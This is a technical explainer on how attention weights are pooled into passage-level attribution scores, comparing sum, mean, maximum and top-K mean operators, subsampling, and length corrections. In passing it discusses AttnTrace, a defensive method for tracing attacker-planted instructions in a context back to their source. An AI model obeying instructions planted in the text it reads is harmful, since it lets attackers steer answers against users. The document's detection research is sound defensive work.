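# Pooling token-level attention into passage-level attribution scores in long contexts

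## What does a passage-level attention score measure, and how is it built?

A language model often answers a question from a long text in its prompt, such as a contract or a batch of search results. To check the answer, a reader has to find the part of the text it came from. Context attribution automates this by giving each passage a score for how much it contributed to the answer. Attention is one convenient source of these scores because the model already computes it while writing. But attention consists of billions of small weights between pairs of words or word fragments, and different ways of combining them into one score per passage can rank different passages first for the same answer.

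A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers that revise the vector step by step. Every layer contains several attention heads, units that work in parallel and bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. A head compares the current token with each earlier token, which gives a raw score for every pair, and then applies the softmax function, which turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

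$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_{t,i})}{\sum_m \exp(\alpha_{t,m})}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the raw score for earlier token $i$ when the model is at token $t$, and the attention weight $A_{t,i}$ is the share of the head's attention at $t$ that goes to $i$. The head multiplies a second vector from each token, its "value", by that token's weight and sums the results. The layer then adds the heads' output to its input vector. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a token's vector carries forward what it held before, whatever the heads contribute.

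An attention weight measures the share of a head's attention that a token receives, which can differ from the token's effect on the output. A head can give 30% of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, and the token will add almost nothing to the head's output. In the upper layers, the vector at a token's position also contains information from earlier text, which the lower layers have mixed in. Much of the attention goes to tokens with little content, especially the first token of the prompt and punctuation marks.

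A passage-level attention score reduces many attention weights to one number. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, a 200-token answer and a 32,000-token context produce about 6.6 billion weights, because each of the 1,024 heads assigns a weight to every context token at every answer token. If the context is split into 100 passages of equal length, each passage's score combines about 66 million of these weights. Fast attention implementations do not store the full set, so *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) recomputes the weights it needs from the model's saved internal states.

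### The pooling rule

The full recipe from attention weights to one score per passage is a pooling rule. Most rules follow the same chain of steps, with a choice to make at each:

1. Choose the tokens to read from. These can be all the answer tokens, one sentence of the answer, only its first token, or the tokens of the user's question.
2. Weight the layers and heads. The simplest rule counts them all equally. Others keep only the late layers, or only certain heads, or fit a weight for each head. Attention rollout averages the heads within each layer but does not average across layers: it multiplies the layers' averaged attention matrices together, each mixed with the identity matrix to stand for the residual connection.
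3. Combine the passage's tokens. Adding up their weights gives the attention mass. The alternatives are the average, the single highest weight, and the top-K mean, which averages over only the K most attended tokens.
4. Correct for length. A 500-token passage has more chances to collect attention than a 50-token one, and length normalization tries to take that advantage away.

With a sum at the third step and no length correction, the whole chain fits in a line:

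$$s(P) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\;\sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell h}\sum_{i \in P} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$$

$T$ is the set of tokens whose attention is measured, $P$ is the set of tokens in the passage, and $w_{\ell h}$ is the weight of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. If the head weights are equal and sum to 1, the score is the fraction of the model's attention that goes to the passage, averaged over the heads and the tokens in $T$, so a score of 0.12 means 12%. This interpretation no longer holds if a method replaces the sum with a maximum or fits head weights that can be negative.

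Scores of this kind go back to Izacard and Grave (2020), who used them in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* to train a retriever, the component that fetches passages from a large collection. In place of human labels for the right passages, they used the attention of a "reader", the model that answers from the fetched passages. In a first check, they started with 100 passages per question and kept the ten with the highest attention scores. The reader's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 48.2% to 46.8%, compared with 42.9% when they kept the ten that an existing retriever had ranked highest. They also compared several ways of pooling the scores.

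Two lines of work followed in 2024, both on general-purpose chat models. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, read attention from the question's tokens to re-order search results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, gave context attribution its formal definition and used attention mass as a baseline for their own method, which works by removing parts of the context. The 2025 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, AT2, then fitted one coefficient per head. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for tracing malicious instructions and corrupted facts back to the text that contains them, introduced a top-K mean. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, carried attention mass over to images, audio and video, and *InfoMem* (2026), on training agents that manage a long memory, includes two attention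 scores for candidate contexts. Side by side, the rules differ at nearly every step:

| Rule | Read from | Layers and heads | Passage's tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izacard and Grave | first answer token | all, averaged | average of raw scores, before the softmax |
| Chen and colleagues | question tokens, minus a reading with "N/A" as the question | all, summed | sum, after dropping tokens with abnormally low scores |
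| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024 baseline | answer tokens | all, averaged | sum |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, AT2 | answer tokens | one fitted coefficient per head | sum |
| *InfoMem*, mass | tokens of the correct answer | final layer, averaged | sum |
| *InfoMem*, top-1 | tokens of the correct answer | final layer, averaged | highest weight |
| Yan and colleagues | answer tokens | last third of the layers, averaged | sum |

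The subtraction in the second row partly corrects for attention to tokens, such as punctuation, that have no bearing on whether a document is relevant. Chen and colleagues found that the "N/A" reading picked up strong attention to these tokens.

The table does not show the order of the steps, which can change the result when one of them is a maximum. Sums and averages can be swapped freely. Suppose the answer has two tokens and only one head counts. Passage A also has two tokens. The first answer token gives a weight of 0.4 to one of them and nothing to the other, and the second answer token does the reverse. In passage B, one token gets 0.3 from each answer token and the rest get nothing. Taking the highest weight at each answer token and then averaging gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.3. Averaging over the answer tokens first gives each of A's tokens 0.2, so A's maximum is 0.2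 and B's is still 0.3. The top-1 score in *InfoMem* takes the maximum first, whereas *AttnTrace* picks its K tokens by their average attention. Order also matters for the softmax, so a rule that averages raw scores is not interchangeable with one that averages attention weights.

### Relevance and contribution

The score is computed the same way whether the tokens in $T$ come from the question or the answer, but it measures something different in each case.

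Chen and colleagues assume that a relevant document draws more attention while the model processes the question. They put the question after the documents, since a token in these models can attend only to what precedes it, and they never have the model generate an answer. Their score therefore measures how relevant a document is to the question. Attention from the answer tokens, by contrast, is supposed to show which passage drove the words the model produced. In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution and distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support a statement. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, that sentence caused the claim even though no passage supports it.

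A passage's relevance to the user's question can differ from its contribution to the model's answer. For example, an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page can determine the answer even if it has nothing to do with the question. A passage can also be on topic but make no difference, because the model would have given the same answer from its training.

This is why good results in re-ranking do not automatically carry over to attribution. The evidence from answer tokens is also more mixed. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their attention-mass baseline against the effects of removing sentences, it came close to their own method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, under the same pooling rule. Izacard and Grave's 2020 work falls between re-ranking and attribution. They read attention from an answer token, but used it to label passages for relevance, and they checked whether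 the reader model could still answer correctly from the passages that remained. *InfoMem* also falls between the two, since it reads attention from the tokens of the correct answer, which the model did not generate.

### Two yardsticks

One way to test a passage score is to take questions whose source passages are known and check how high the score ranks those passages. Precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked passages that are true sources, and recall at k is the share of the true sources that appear in the top k. Search researchers often prefer nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which adds up credit for each relevant passage in the top ten, with less credit for lower ranks, and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. The maximum is therefore 1, which papers usually report as 100.

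Chen and colleagues' method averaged 60.4 on this measure when Llama-3.1 8B re-ranked 100 documents per query, against 52.0 for RankGPT, which has the same model write out a ranking. Those averages count every query equally. When every dataset counts equally instead, the scores are 49.1 and 48.6, so the size of the advantage depends a lot on which datasets one cares about.

Relevance labels of this sort cannot show what drove an answer. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) instead construct cases in which the answer reveals its source. They show a model a false passage, such as one that places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, the passage is the source. When they add a second false passage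 that names Calgary, the answer also shows which of the two the model used. Across five models and four datasets, plain attention was a poor guide to the source in most of the scenarios. However, the design only tests contexts that contradict what the model learned in training, and most documents that people paste into a prompt do not.

The other yardstick is the removal test, which deletes or masks a passage and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two versions of this test, and later attribution work has largely adopted them.

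The top-k drop is the log-probability of the original answer given the full context, minus the log-probability of that same answer after the k highest-scoring passages are removed. A larger drop means that the answer depended more on the passages with the highest scores.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates passage scores using many random removals of passages. For each removal, the scores of the remaining passages are summed, and the probability the model now gives the original answer is recorded. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and probabilities. It equals 1 if both rank the removals in the same order, and it is near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

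The top-k drop and the LDS can disagree about the same scores. Adding a constant to every passage's score leaves the ranking and the top-k drop unchanged, but it can change the LDS because the summed scores then also depend on how many passages remain. A pooling rule that orders passages correctly but gets the proportions wrong may therefore do well on the top-k drop and poorly on the LDS.

Methods also differ in how they "remove" a passage. ContextCite deletes the text, while AT2 leaves it in place and blocks all attention to it. Yan and colleagues replace it with the same number of blank tokens so that nothing else shifts position. From the resulting drop, they subtract the drop from hiding the same number of random passages, and they call the difference "lift". Sun and colleagues object to removal tests in general because a text with holes in it is unlike anything the model normally sees,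 which may cause part of the measured effect.

A deeper problem arises when the passage repeats something the model learned in training. Removing it then barely changes the answer, so the passage looks irrelevant even if it states the answer outright. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that the top-k drop and the LDS cannot expose this because both are removal tests. They fine-tuned models on some of the material and compared how attribution methods ranked the same segments before and after. For the four methods they tested on LLaMA 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They count this as a failure because the segment supports the answer in both cases. On the contributive definition, however, a passage contributes less when the model no longer needs it,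 so a low score is correct. A better pooling rule would not resolve this disagreement about what the score should measure.

How far the two yardsticks diverge in practice shows in a comparison by Yan and colleagues on questions about long documents, each with 15 quotes as candidate sources. They measured agreement with human-marked evidence by AUROC, the probability that a true evidence quote ranks above another quote, and the effect of removal by lift, here with the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and the top two quotes hidden:

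| Method | Agreement with human evidence (AUROC) | Effect of removal (lift) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention mass | 0.829 | 0.351 |
| Text similarity | 0.763 | 0.216 |
| ContextCite | 0.743 | 0.389 |
| Removing each quote in turn | 0.721 | 0.368 |

Text similarity compares the answer with each quote without using the model's internals. It beats both removal-based methods at finding the quotes that people marked, but it is by far the worst at finding the quotes the answer depended on. The last column favors the removal-based methods because they measure nearly the same thing as the test. Attention mass does well at both tasks here, but on another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the same rule reached only about a quarter of the removal-based methods' lift on the document questions.

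## Does it matter whether token scores are summed, averaged or reduced to the highest?

Each way of combining a passage's tokens makes its own assumption about where the evidence sits. Suppose that averaging over the chosen heads and answer tokens has left one number, $a_i$, for each token $i$ in a passage $P$ of $n$ tokens. Four operators are in common use:

- The sum, or attention mass, is $\sum_{i \in P} a_i$. All attention counts equally wherever it falls, so the sum suits evidence that runs through the whole passage. Many faint weights can outvote a few high ones.
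- The mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in P} a_i$. It assumes that a responsible passage draws attention along most of its length. If a long passage contains one decisive sentence, the other sentences dilute it.
- The maximum is $\max_{i \in P} a_i$. It assumes that a single token is enough to give the source away, and it ignores the rest of the passage.
- The top-K mean is $\frac{1}{\min(K,n)}\sum_{i \in R_K} a_i$, where $R_K$ contains the K most attended tokens, or all of them if the passage has fewer than K. It assumes that the evidence sits in a handful of tokens.

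In an invented example with three passages, summing the token scores ranks passage A first, averaging them ranks B first, and taking the highest ranks C first. Passage A has 200 tokens that score 0.0008 each. Passage B has 5 tokens that score 0.008 each and 35 that score 0.0012 each. Passage C has 1 token that scores 0.030 and 99 that score 0.0004 each.

| Operator | A | B | C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
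| Sum | 0.160 | 0.082 | 0.070 | A, B, C |
| Mean | 0.0008 | 0.0021 | 0.0007 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | 0.0008 | 0.0080 | 0.0300 | C, B, A |
| Top-5 mean | 0.0008 | 0.0080 | 0.0063 | B, C, A |

The same weights give three different winners, and any of them could be the true source. If the answer condenses everything in A, we would expect low, even attention across A. If the answer copies a five-token date from B, the mean and the top-5 mean are right. If C's one high token is a name that the answer repeats, the maximum is right, but that token might also be a comma, which would be little evidence that the answer came from C.

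The top-K mean equals the maximum when K = 1 and the mean once K reaches the length of the longest passage. In the example, C ranks first for K = 1, 2 and 3, and B ranks first from K = 4 upward. A passes C for second place only when K exceeds 74. No value of K puts A first, because A's highest weight is below B's mean. Tuning K therefore cannot reproduce the sum's ranking, which rests on a different idea of what makes a passage responsible.

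The operators also produce different proportions. The maximum gives C almost four times the score of B, while the top-5 mean gives B a score about a quarter higher than that of C. This matters for the linear datamodeling score, which adds up the scores of several passages. The attention mass on two passages together is the sum of their separate masses, but the sum of two maxima does not correspond to any quantity of attention.

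### Mean against maximum

The direct comparisons give different results, partly because they test different things. In the oldest, Izacard and Grave used each pooling rule to score the passages that BM25, a standard keyword search method, had found for questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. They then trained a retriever to imitate each rule's scores and measured how often its top results included a passage with the correct answer.

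Averaging over a passage's tokens worked better than taking the highest score. With the mean, the top five results contained the answer for 64.7% of questions and the top 20 for 76.4%, compared with 61.2% and 72.5% with the maximum. The other four changes tested, which included taking the maximum over heads or over layers, lowered the top-five figure by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, so the method of combining tokens mattered more than the other choices. The maximum still kept about three quarters of the improvement over BM25 alone, which had reached 59.3% in the top 20. The final answers barely changed, with the reader exactly correct on 46.8% of questions with the mean and 46.0% with the maximum.

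It would be a mistake to read this as a victory for averaging attention weights, because the scores were raw ones from before the softmax. For one head and one answer token, the softmax weight is $A_i = e^{\alpha_i}/Z$, where the denominator $Z$ is the same for every passage. Taking logarithms and averaging over the passage gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in P}\alpha_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in P}\log A_i + \log Z$$

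The mean of the raw scores therefore ranks passages by the geometric mean of their weights, so isolated peaks raise a passage's score very little. If the weights in the example came from a single head, C's one high token would raise its ordinary mean 74% above the mean of its other tokens, but its geometric mean by only 4%. Within one head, the maximum picks the same passage from raw scores as from weights, because the softmax preserves order. Izacard and Grave thus compared the maximum with an average that discounts peaks far more than an average of attention weights would.

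Two more features of the test make its result hard to apply elsewhere. The reader processes each passage together with the question and the article's title, and the pool includes those tokens, so the highest score may not belong to the passage's own text. The retriever also learns from the sizes of the gaps between pooled scores, not just their order, so an operator that produces larger gaps trains it differently even if the ranking is identical. Some of the 3.5 points may come from that difference in scale.

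*Retrieval as Attention* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses two different operators in one model. To score a document for a question, it takes the highest raw attention score from each question token to any token in the document, then averages these maxima over the question. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that a relevant document should offer a good match for as many of the question's tokens as possible. Unlike a single maximum over the whole passage, this score can draw on several places in the document, up to one per question token. To train it, they measured how much each document had helped with the answer by summing the attention weights after the softmax. They don't compare the operators directly, but using both makes sense because document scoring can rely on the best matches alone, while the training target has to divide a fixed total among the documents.

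For attention weights themselves, *InfoMem* reports a much larger difference, in the opposite direction. The test used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each answer is a phrase from a given passage. For each question, a separate model wrote two false versions of the passage that kept its topic and style but changed the key facts. The test included only questions that the scoring model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got wrong without the passage and right with it. Each score then ranked the three versions, and the results were compared by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the true passage comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, averaged over the questions.

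| Score | Mean reciprocal rank |
| --- | --- |
| Attention mass | 0.588 |
| Random order | 0.611 |
| Text similarity, three models | 0.714 to 0.727 |
| Strongest token | 0.792 |
| Gain in probability of the correct answer | 0.977 |

Ranking the passages at random would give a mean reciprocal rank equal to the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and attention mass did slightly worse. The mean reciprocal ranks imply that the true passage came first between 58% and 69% of the time with the strongest token, but only between 18% and 38% with attention mass. Both scores used the same model, answer tokens, layer and averaging over heads.

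The design helps explain the gap. The instructions for writing the false versions prohibited revealing the correct answer, while the true passage normally contains it word for word. An answer token can therefore attend strongly to its own copy in the true passage, which raises the maximum. The total attention on the passage may hardly change, because the three versions are otherwise so similar. The model also read each version in a separate prompt, so the passages never competed for attention. The total therefore measures how much attention goes to the passage instead of to the question or the start of the prompt, and this has little reason to depend on whether the facts are right.

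The result is good evidence for using the maximum when a short answer copies a phrase and the alternatives are near-duplicates. It is much weaker evidence for using it when a summary draws on a whole page. Answer length also doesn't explain why the average did better in the 2020 study, since those questions had short answers too. The raw scores seem the most likely reason for the discrepancy, but neither study tested the other's pooling rule.

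Sometimes the evidence is spread across several tokens, or even several passages. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models a series of worked examples followed by a question. Nearly all the examples fitted two possible rules, such as "add two letters" and "double the number of letters", and a single example settled which rule was correct. They tested whether attribution scores could identify that example. For their main results they summed the token scores within each example, and in an appendix they tried the maximum instead. Summed attention weights generally failed to identify the deciding example.

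This failure is only weak evidence against the sum in particular. The deciding example is informative only in comparison with another one, so it does not fit the assumptions behind any of the four operators. With Gemma-2-2B, even erasing each example in turn ranked the deciding example first only 50% to 56% of the time on four of the five such tasks. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models' default preferences, because a model that already leans toward the correct rule gives the right answer without the example.

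### AttnTrace: a few tokens, many subsamples

*AttnTrace* takes the middle course between mean and maximum. To find planted text, it uses the top-K mean, by default with K = 5. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 40% of the passages at random and put them in a prompt with the instruction and the original answer. The model processes this answer but does not generate a new one.
2. For every token in the drawn passages, average the attention weights over all layers, heads and answer tokens.
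3. Score each drawn passage by the mean of its five highest averages.
4. Repeat with 30 random draws and average the scores.

In symbols, with $B$ draws $\mathcal{C}_1, \dots, \mathcal{C}_B$ and $e_b(P)$ for the top-K mean of passage $P$ in draw $b$, the final score is

$$s(P) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[P \in \mathcal{C}_b]\; e_b(P)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the passage is in the draw and 0 otherwise.

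The subsampling deals with a problem that no operator on its own can solve. If five passages all support the same answer, they split the attention that one of them would have received alone. A short calculation shows why. Suppose $m$ tokens have raw scores no more than $\Delta$ below the highest of them. Each of the others then adds at least $e^{-\Delta}$ times as much to the softmax's denominator as the highest one does, so the highest weight among them satisfies

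$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta = 1$, two such tokens cap the highest weight at 0.73, and ten cap it at 0.23. If the raw scores are equal, the cap is $1/m$. *AttnTrace* then replaces $\Delta$ with a measure of how much the tokens' internal vectors differ. That version is less helpful because its estimate of the gap grows with $m$. If the difference between the vectors stays fixed as $m$ increases, the cap eventually stops falling and climbs back toward 1.

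An experiment on questions from the HotpotQA dataset supports the basic claim. The highest weight on any planted token fell steadily as the number of planted passages rose. Each planted passage replaced a clean one, so the total length of the context stayed the same.

Smaller weights do not by themselves change a ranking. Within one softmax, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their own raw scores, so if those scores don't change, removing other passages raises both weights by the same factor. But the ranking can change when a rule averages over heads. Suppose one head gives all its attention to the five responsible passages, 0.2 each, and another gives 0.3 to an irrelevant passage and the rest to the first token of the prompt. The average is 0.10 for each responsible passage and 0.15 for the irrelevant one. If a draw of passages contains the irrelevant passage but only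 two of the five responsible ones, those two get 0.5 each from the first head and average 0.25, which is higher than the irrelevant passage's 0.15. Removing passages can also change the raw scores, because the upper layers work on vectors that already mix in earlier text.

With 50 passages, five of them planted, a random draw of 20 leaves each planted passage in it competing with about 1.6 other planted passages on average, instead of four. However, if only one passage is responsible for the answer, 60% of the draws leave it out. The model still reads an answer that came from the missing passage, so its attention shifts to other text, which could inflate the scores of passages that played no part. This did not happen in one small test with a single planted text after ten clean documents. Using attention from only one layer, the method ranked the planted text first in every case where that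 text had produced the answer.

The method also did well in tests where two planted texts caused an answer only in combination, even though a given pair of passages appears together in only about 16% of draws. The five highest-scoring passages included 98% of the planted texts in one setting and 99% in another. TracLLM, a much slower method that removes combinations of passages, found 98% and 91% in the same settings.

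The formula is flawed because it divides by all 30 draws rather than only those in which the passage appeared. A passage appears in 12 draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so two passages that score the same whenever they appear can end up with different final scores. One that appears 15 times scores 67% higher than one that appears 9 times. Among 50 passages, the most frequently drawn will typically appear about 18 times and the least frequently drawn about 6, so chance alone can make their scores differ by a factor of three.

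Dividing by each passage's own count would remove this noise. The noise probably does little harm when planted text scores far above everything else, but it could matter more for an ordinary answer whose candidate passages score within 20% or 30% of each other. More draws also help, because the relative noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. In the published tests, precision and recall improved with more draws at first and then levelled off.

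### How much of the gain comes from K?

*AttnTrace* varies one setting at a time on long documents with planted instructions, cut into 100-word passages. Overall results were best with K between 5 and 10 and declined gradually at larger values. K mattered most when the draws were small. With 10% of the passages per draw and five planted instructions, K = 5 improved precision by 10% and recall by 7% over K = 100. The paper treats K = 100 as plain averaging, but this is only approximate because 100 English words usually make more than 100 tokens, and the least attended ones are still left out.

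The choice of operator affects the results, but by less than the method's overall advantage. On the same dataset, the full method reached a precision of 0.99, against 0.77 for plain averaging over the whole context. If switching from K = 5 to K = 100 reduces performance by about 10% at most while subsampling is on, then subsampling probably accounts for more of the improvement than the operator does. Subsampling also increased the time to score one answer from 2.1 to 21.7 seconds, although the shorter prompts cut memory use almost in half for a 30,000-token context.

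The tests also suit a small K because a planted instruction fills only part of a 100-word passage, so most of the passage's tokens are irrelevant. An answer that paraphrases three paragraphs of a report would be a harder case, and the best K for it could well be larger. None of the comparisons covers that kind of answer, where the sum ought to do best.

### Do the highest weights fall on punctuation?

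Punctuation draws so much attention that the maximum and the top-K mean could reflect a passage's periods instead of its content. Chen and colleagues treat this attention as a bias and subtract it.

*AttnTrace* suggests the opposite, that the model may use these tokens to collect the sentence's content, but does not test this directly. If it does, a high weight on a period would mean that the model is drawing on a summary of the sentence, and the weights on the ordinary words would be the noise.

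Some of its results do fit. For one HotpotQA question with ten planted passages, the researchers compared the vectors at the model's fifth layer for the final tokens, usually periods, of the planted and clean passages. The vectors from the planted passages formed their own cluster, which would be odd if a final period recorded only that a sentence had ended. But this is one question and one layer, and the planted passages all argued for the same answer, so their last few words may have been alike. A vector can also hold a sentence's content without the model using that content in its answer.

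The results for K also provide indirect support. If the five highest weights in each passage were mostly meaningless, adding the other tokens should have helped, but it hurt. A 100-word passage has roughly five to seven sentences, so a K between 5 and 10 is about what we would expect if each sentence had one such gathering point. This is only a guess, and the same K would also fit a passage with a handful of important words.

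The two views of punctuation are compatible, because a period may receive some attention whatever the sentence says, and more when the sentence matters. The fixed part would largely cancel out when comparing passages of ordinary prose, since they all have periods. It would not cancel out when comparing prose with a table or a block of code, so there the maximum and the top-K mean could favor a passage for its formatting. A direct test would be to compute the top-K mean with and without punctuation tokens and see which version better predicts the effect of removing each passage. If the version without punctuation did worse, the periods would be carrying information about the source.

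## How does passage length distort the score, and what corrects it?

A sum favors long passages because every extra token adds a little attention, while a mean dilutes a long passage's one decisive sentence. The two operators disagree about a pair of passages only under a specific condition. Let the longer passage have $n_L$ tokens with an average score of $m_L$, and the shorter one $n_S$ tokens with an average of $m_S$. The sum puts the longer passage first when $n_L m_L > n_S m_S$, and the mean puts the shorter one first when $m_S > m_L$. Both hold exactly when

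$$1 < \frac{m_S}{m_L} < \frac{n_L}{n_S}$$

The sum and the mean rank two passages differently only when the shorter passage has the higher average, but by a smaller factor than the longer passage's advantage in length. They ranked passages A and B differently earlier because B's average was 2.6 times A's but A was five times as long. The sum can't be higher for the shorter passage while the mean is higher for the longer one, because a passage with more tokens and a higher average also has a higher sum.

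If two passages have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean always rank them in the same order, because each sum is the mean multiplied by the same number. The choice between them therefore matters little when a long document is cut into 100-word chunks, as *AttnTrace* does. It still matters slightly because 100 words of plain prose might make 130 tokens, while 100 words full of chemical names might make 200. The choice matters more for retrieved documents, paragraphs and sentences, which vary far more in length.

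Although the maximum depends on a single token, it favors longer passages because they have more chances to contain a stray peak. Suppose one token in 200 gets a high weight for reasons unrelated to the answer. A passage of $n$ tokens then contains at least one such peak with probability $1 - (1 - \tfrac{1}{200})^n$, which is 63% for a 200-token passage and 18% for a 40-token one.

Stray peaks affect the top-K mean less, because a single one makes up only a fifth of the score when K = 5, and a 200-token passage would have five of them less than 0.4% of the time. Very short passages cause a different problem, because one high token in a three-token heading counts for a third of the score instead of a fifth.

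### Does a fixed total of attention prevent the bias?

Summed attention can still favor long documents, although Chen and colleagues argue that their sum avoids this because each question token's attention weights add up to 1. That constraint doesn't determine each document's share. If a question token spread its attention evenly over a 10,000-token prompt, a 500-token document would receive 5% and a 50-token document 0.5%. In one respect, the fixed total even makes the problem worse for short documents, because any attention a long irrelevant document receives is unavailable to the others.

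Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, tested the length bias directly. They picked more than 4,000 cases from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, in which the right document was at most a fifth as long as the longest wrong one. The win rate is the share of these cases in which the right document scored higher than the longest wrong one. Each method sums attention from the question tokens over either all heads, the eight heads that attend most to right documents, or eight "contrastive" heads that attend to right documents more than to wrong ones. "Calibrated" methods also subtract the attention measured with "N/A" as the question.

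| Model and heads | Win rate, plain sum | Win rate, calibrated | nDCG@10, plain sum | nDCG@10, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, all heads | 27.3% | 57.4% | 10.0 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, eight highest-attention heads | 50.0% | 68.0% | 22.9 | 25.5 |
| Mistral 7B, eight contrastive heads | 56.0% | 71.9% | 23.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, all heads | 31.3% | 59.1% | 10.8 | 25.0 |
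| Llama-3.1 8B, eight highest-attention heads | 57.4% | 67.9% | 25.7 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, eight contrastive heads | 57.9% | 69.3% | 26.9 | 29.0 |

When the wrong document is at least five times as long as the right one, the right one can win under the plain sum only if its tokens draw more than five times as much attention on average. With all heads included, the right document won in less than a third of cases, which is worse than the half expected from random scores. Some of this may reflect content, because a longer document has more room for words from the question. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that summing avoids length bias.

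Calibration and head selection seem to fix part of the same problem. On Llama, calibration adds 28 percentage points to the win rate when the method uses all heads, but only 10 or 11 when it uses eight selected ones. Tran and colleagues suggest that selection calibrates implicitly by leaving out weak heads that respond to length. Some of the remaining losses probably have nothing to do with attention, since GPT-4 won only 67% of these cases when asked to write out a ranking.

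The test can detect a bias toward long documents but not one toward short ones. A rule that always ranked the shorter document higher would win every case. Dividing the plain sums by length could raise the win rates in the first column but not lower them, because a shorter document with the larger sum also has the larger mean. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that a rule would score a long document fairly when that document holds the answer.

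Eight of the 13 published win rates, including GPT-4's, match a whole number of cases out of 176 to two decimal places. For example, 31.25% is 55 out of 176. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance with more than 4,000 cases, so some of the figures may come from a much smaller sample. With 176 cases, the margin of error is about seven points. The result for all heads would still hold, but the calibrated contrastive heads' two-point lead over GPT-4 would be within the margin of error.

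### Dividing by length or subtracting a background

A simple model shows why dividing by length is a crude correction. Suppose every token receives a small background weight $b$ regardless of its content, and the evidence in a passage adds a fixed amount $e$. A passage of $n$ tokens then has a sum of $e + bn$ and a mean of $e/n + b$. For the same evidence, the sum rises with length and the mean falls. In the table below, $b$ is 0.0004, and the passages differ only in length and amount of evidence.

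| Passage | Evidence | Sum | Mean | Sum divided by √length | Sum minus background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens, strong evidence | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.00120 | 0.0085 | 0.040 |
| 500 tokens, strong evidence | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.00048 | 0.0107 | 0.040 |
| 50 tokens, weak evidence | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.00060 | 0.0042 | 0.010 |
| 500 tokens, no evidence | 0 | 0.200 | 0.00040 | 0.0089 | 0 |

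The sum ranks the long passage with no evidence above the short one with strong evidence. The mean corrects this but ranks the short passage with weak evidence above the long one with strong evidence. Dividing the sum by the square root of the length is a compromise, but here it still ranks the passage with no evidence second.

No other power of length solves the problem in general. Dividing the sum by $n^p$ narrows the condition for disagreeing with the mean to $1 < m_S/m_L < (n_L/n_S)^{1-p}$, so $p$ sets how much of the length advantage remains. But for any $p$ between 0 and 1, the score $(e + bn)/n^p$ first falls with length and then rises again. The turning point is at

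$$n = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{e}{b}$$

With the square root, this is 100 tokens for a passage with strong evidence and 25 for one with weak evidence. The right power would therefore depend on how much evidence a passage contains, which is what the score is supposed to measure. Dividing by length is still reasonable if the evidence fills most of each passage, because $e$ then grows with $n$ and the mean no longer falls.

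In this model, only subtracting the background recovers the evidence. Chen and colleagues try to measure that background with their "N/A" calibration, which replaces the question with "N/A". They reason that an unbiased language model would give every document the same score when the question has no content, so any differences must come from the model's biases. The extra pass added only about 30% to the processing, because the question comes last and the model can reuse its work on the documents.

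The "N/A" reading also captures biases that dividing by length would miss. Chen and colleagues found that it favored documents at the beginning and end of the prompt, and in one example it gave extra weight to titles, names and punctuation. Without calibration, their nDCG@10 with Llama-3.1 8B fell from 76.1 to 71.3 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 38.1 to 28.8 on FiQA, a set of financial questions. Because calibration adjusts for length and these other biases together, the losses don't show how much of the benefit came from correcting for length.

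The subtraction is exact only if the real question leaves the background unchanged, and there is reason to doubt that it does. A longer question gives its own tokens more to attend to besides the documents. If the background with the real question is a fraction $c$ of the background with "N/A", the calibrated score is

$$e + cbn - bn = e - (1-c)\,bn$$

With $c = 0.9$ and strong evidence, the 50-token passage in the table would score 0.038 and the 500-token one 0.020, so calibration would have replaced a bias toward long passages with one toward short ones. If $c$ is above 1, some of the original bias remains. Adding a constant to every document's score wouldn't fix this because the error grows with length. One could estimate the error by checking whether the calibrated scores of documents known to be irrelevant rise or fall with length.

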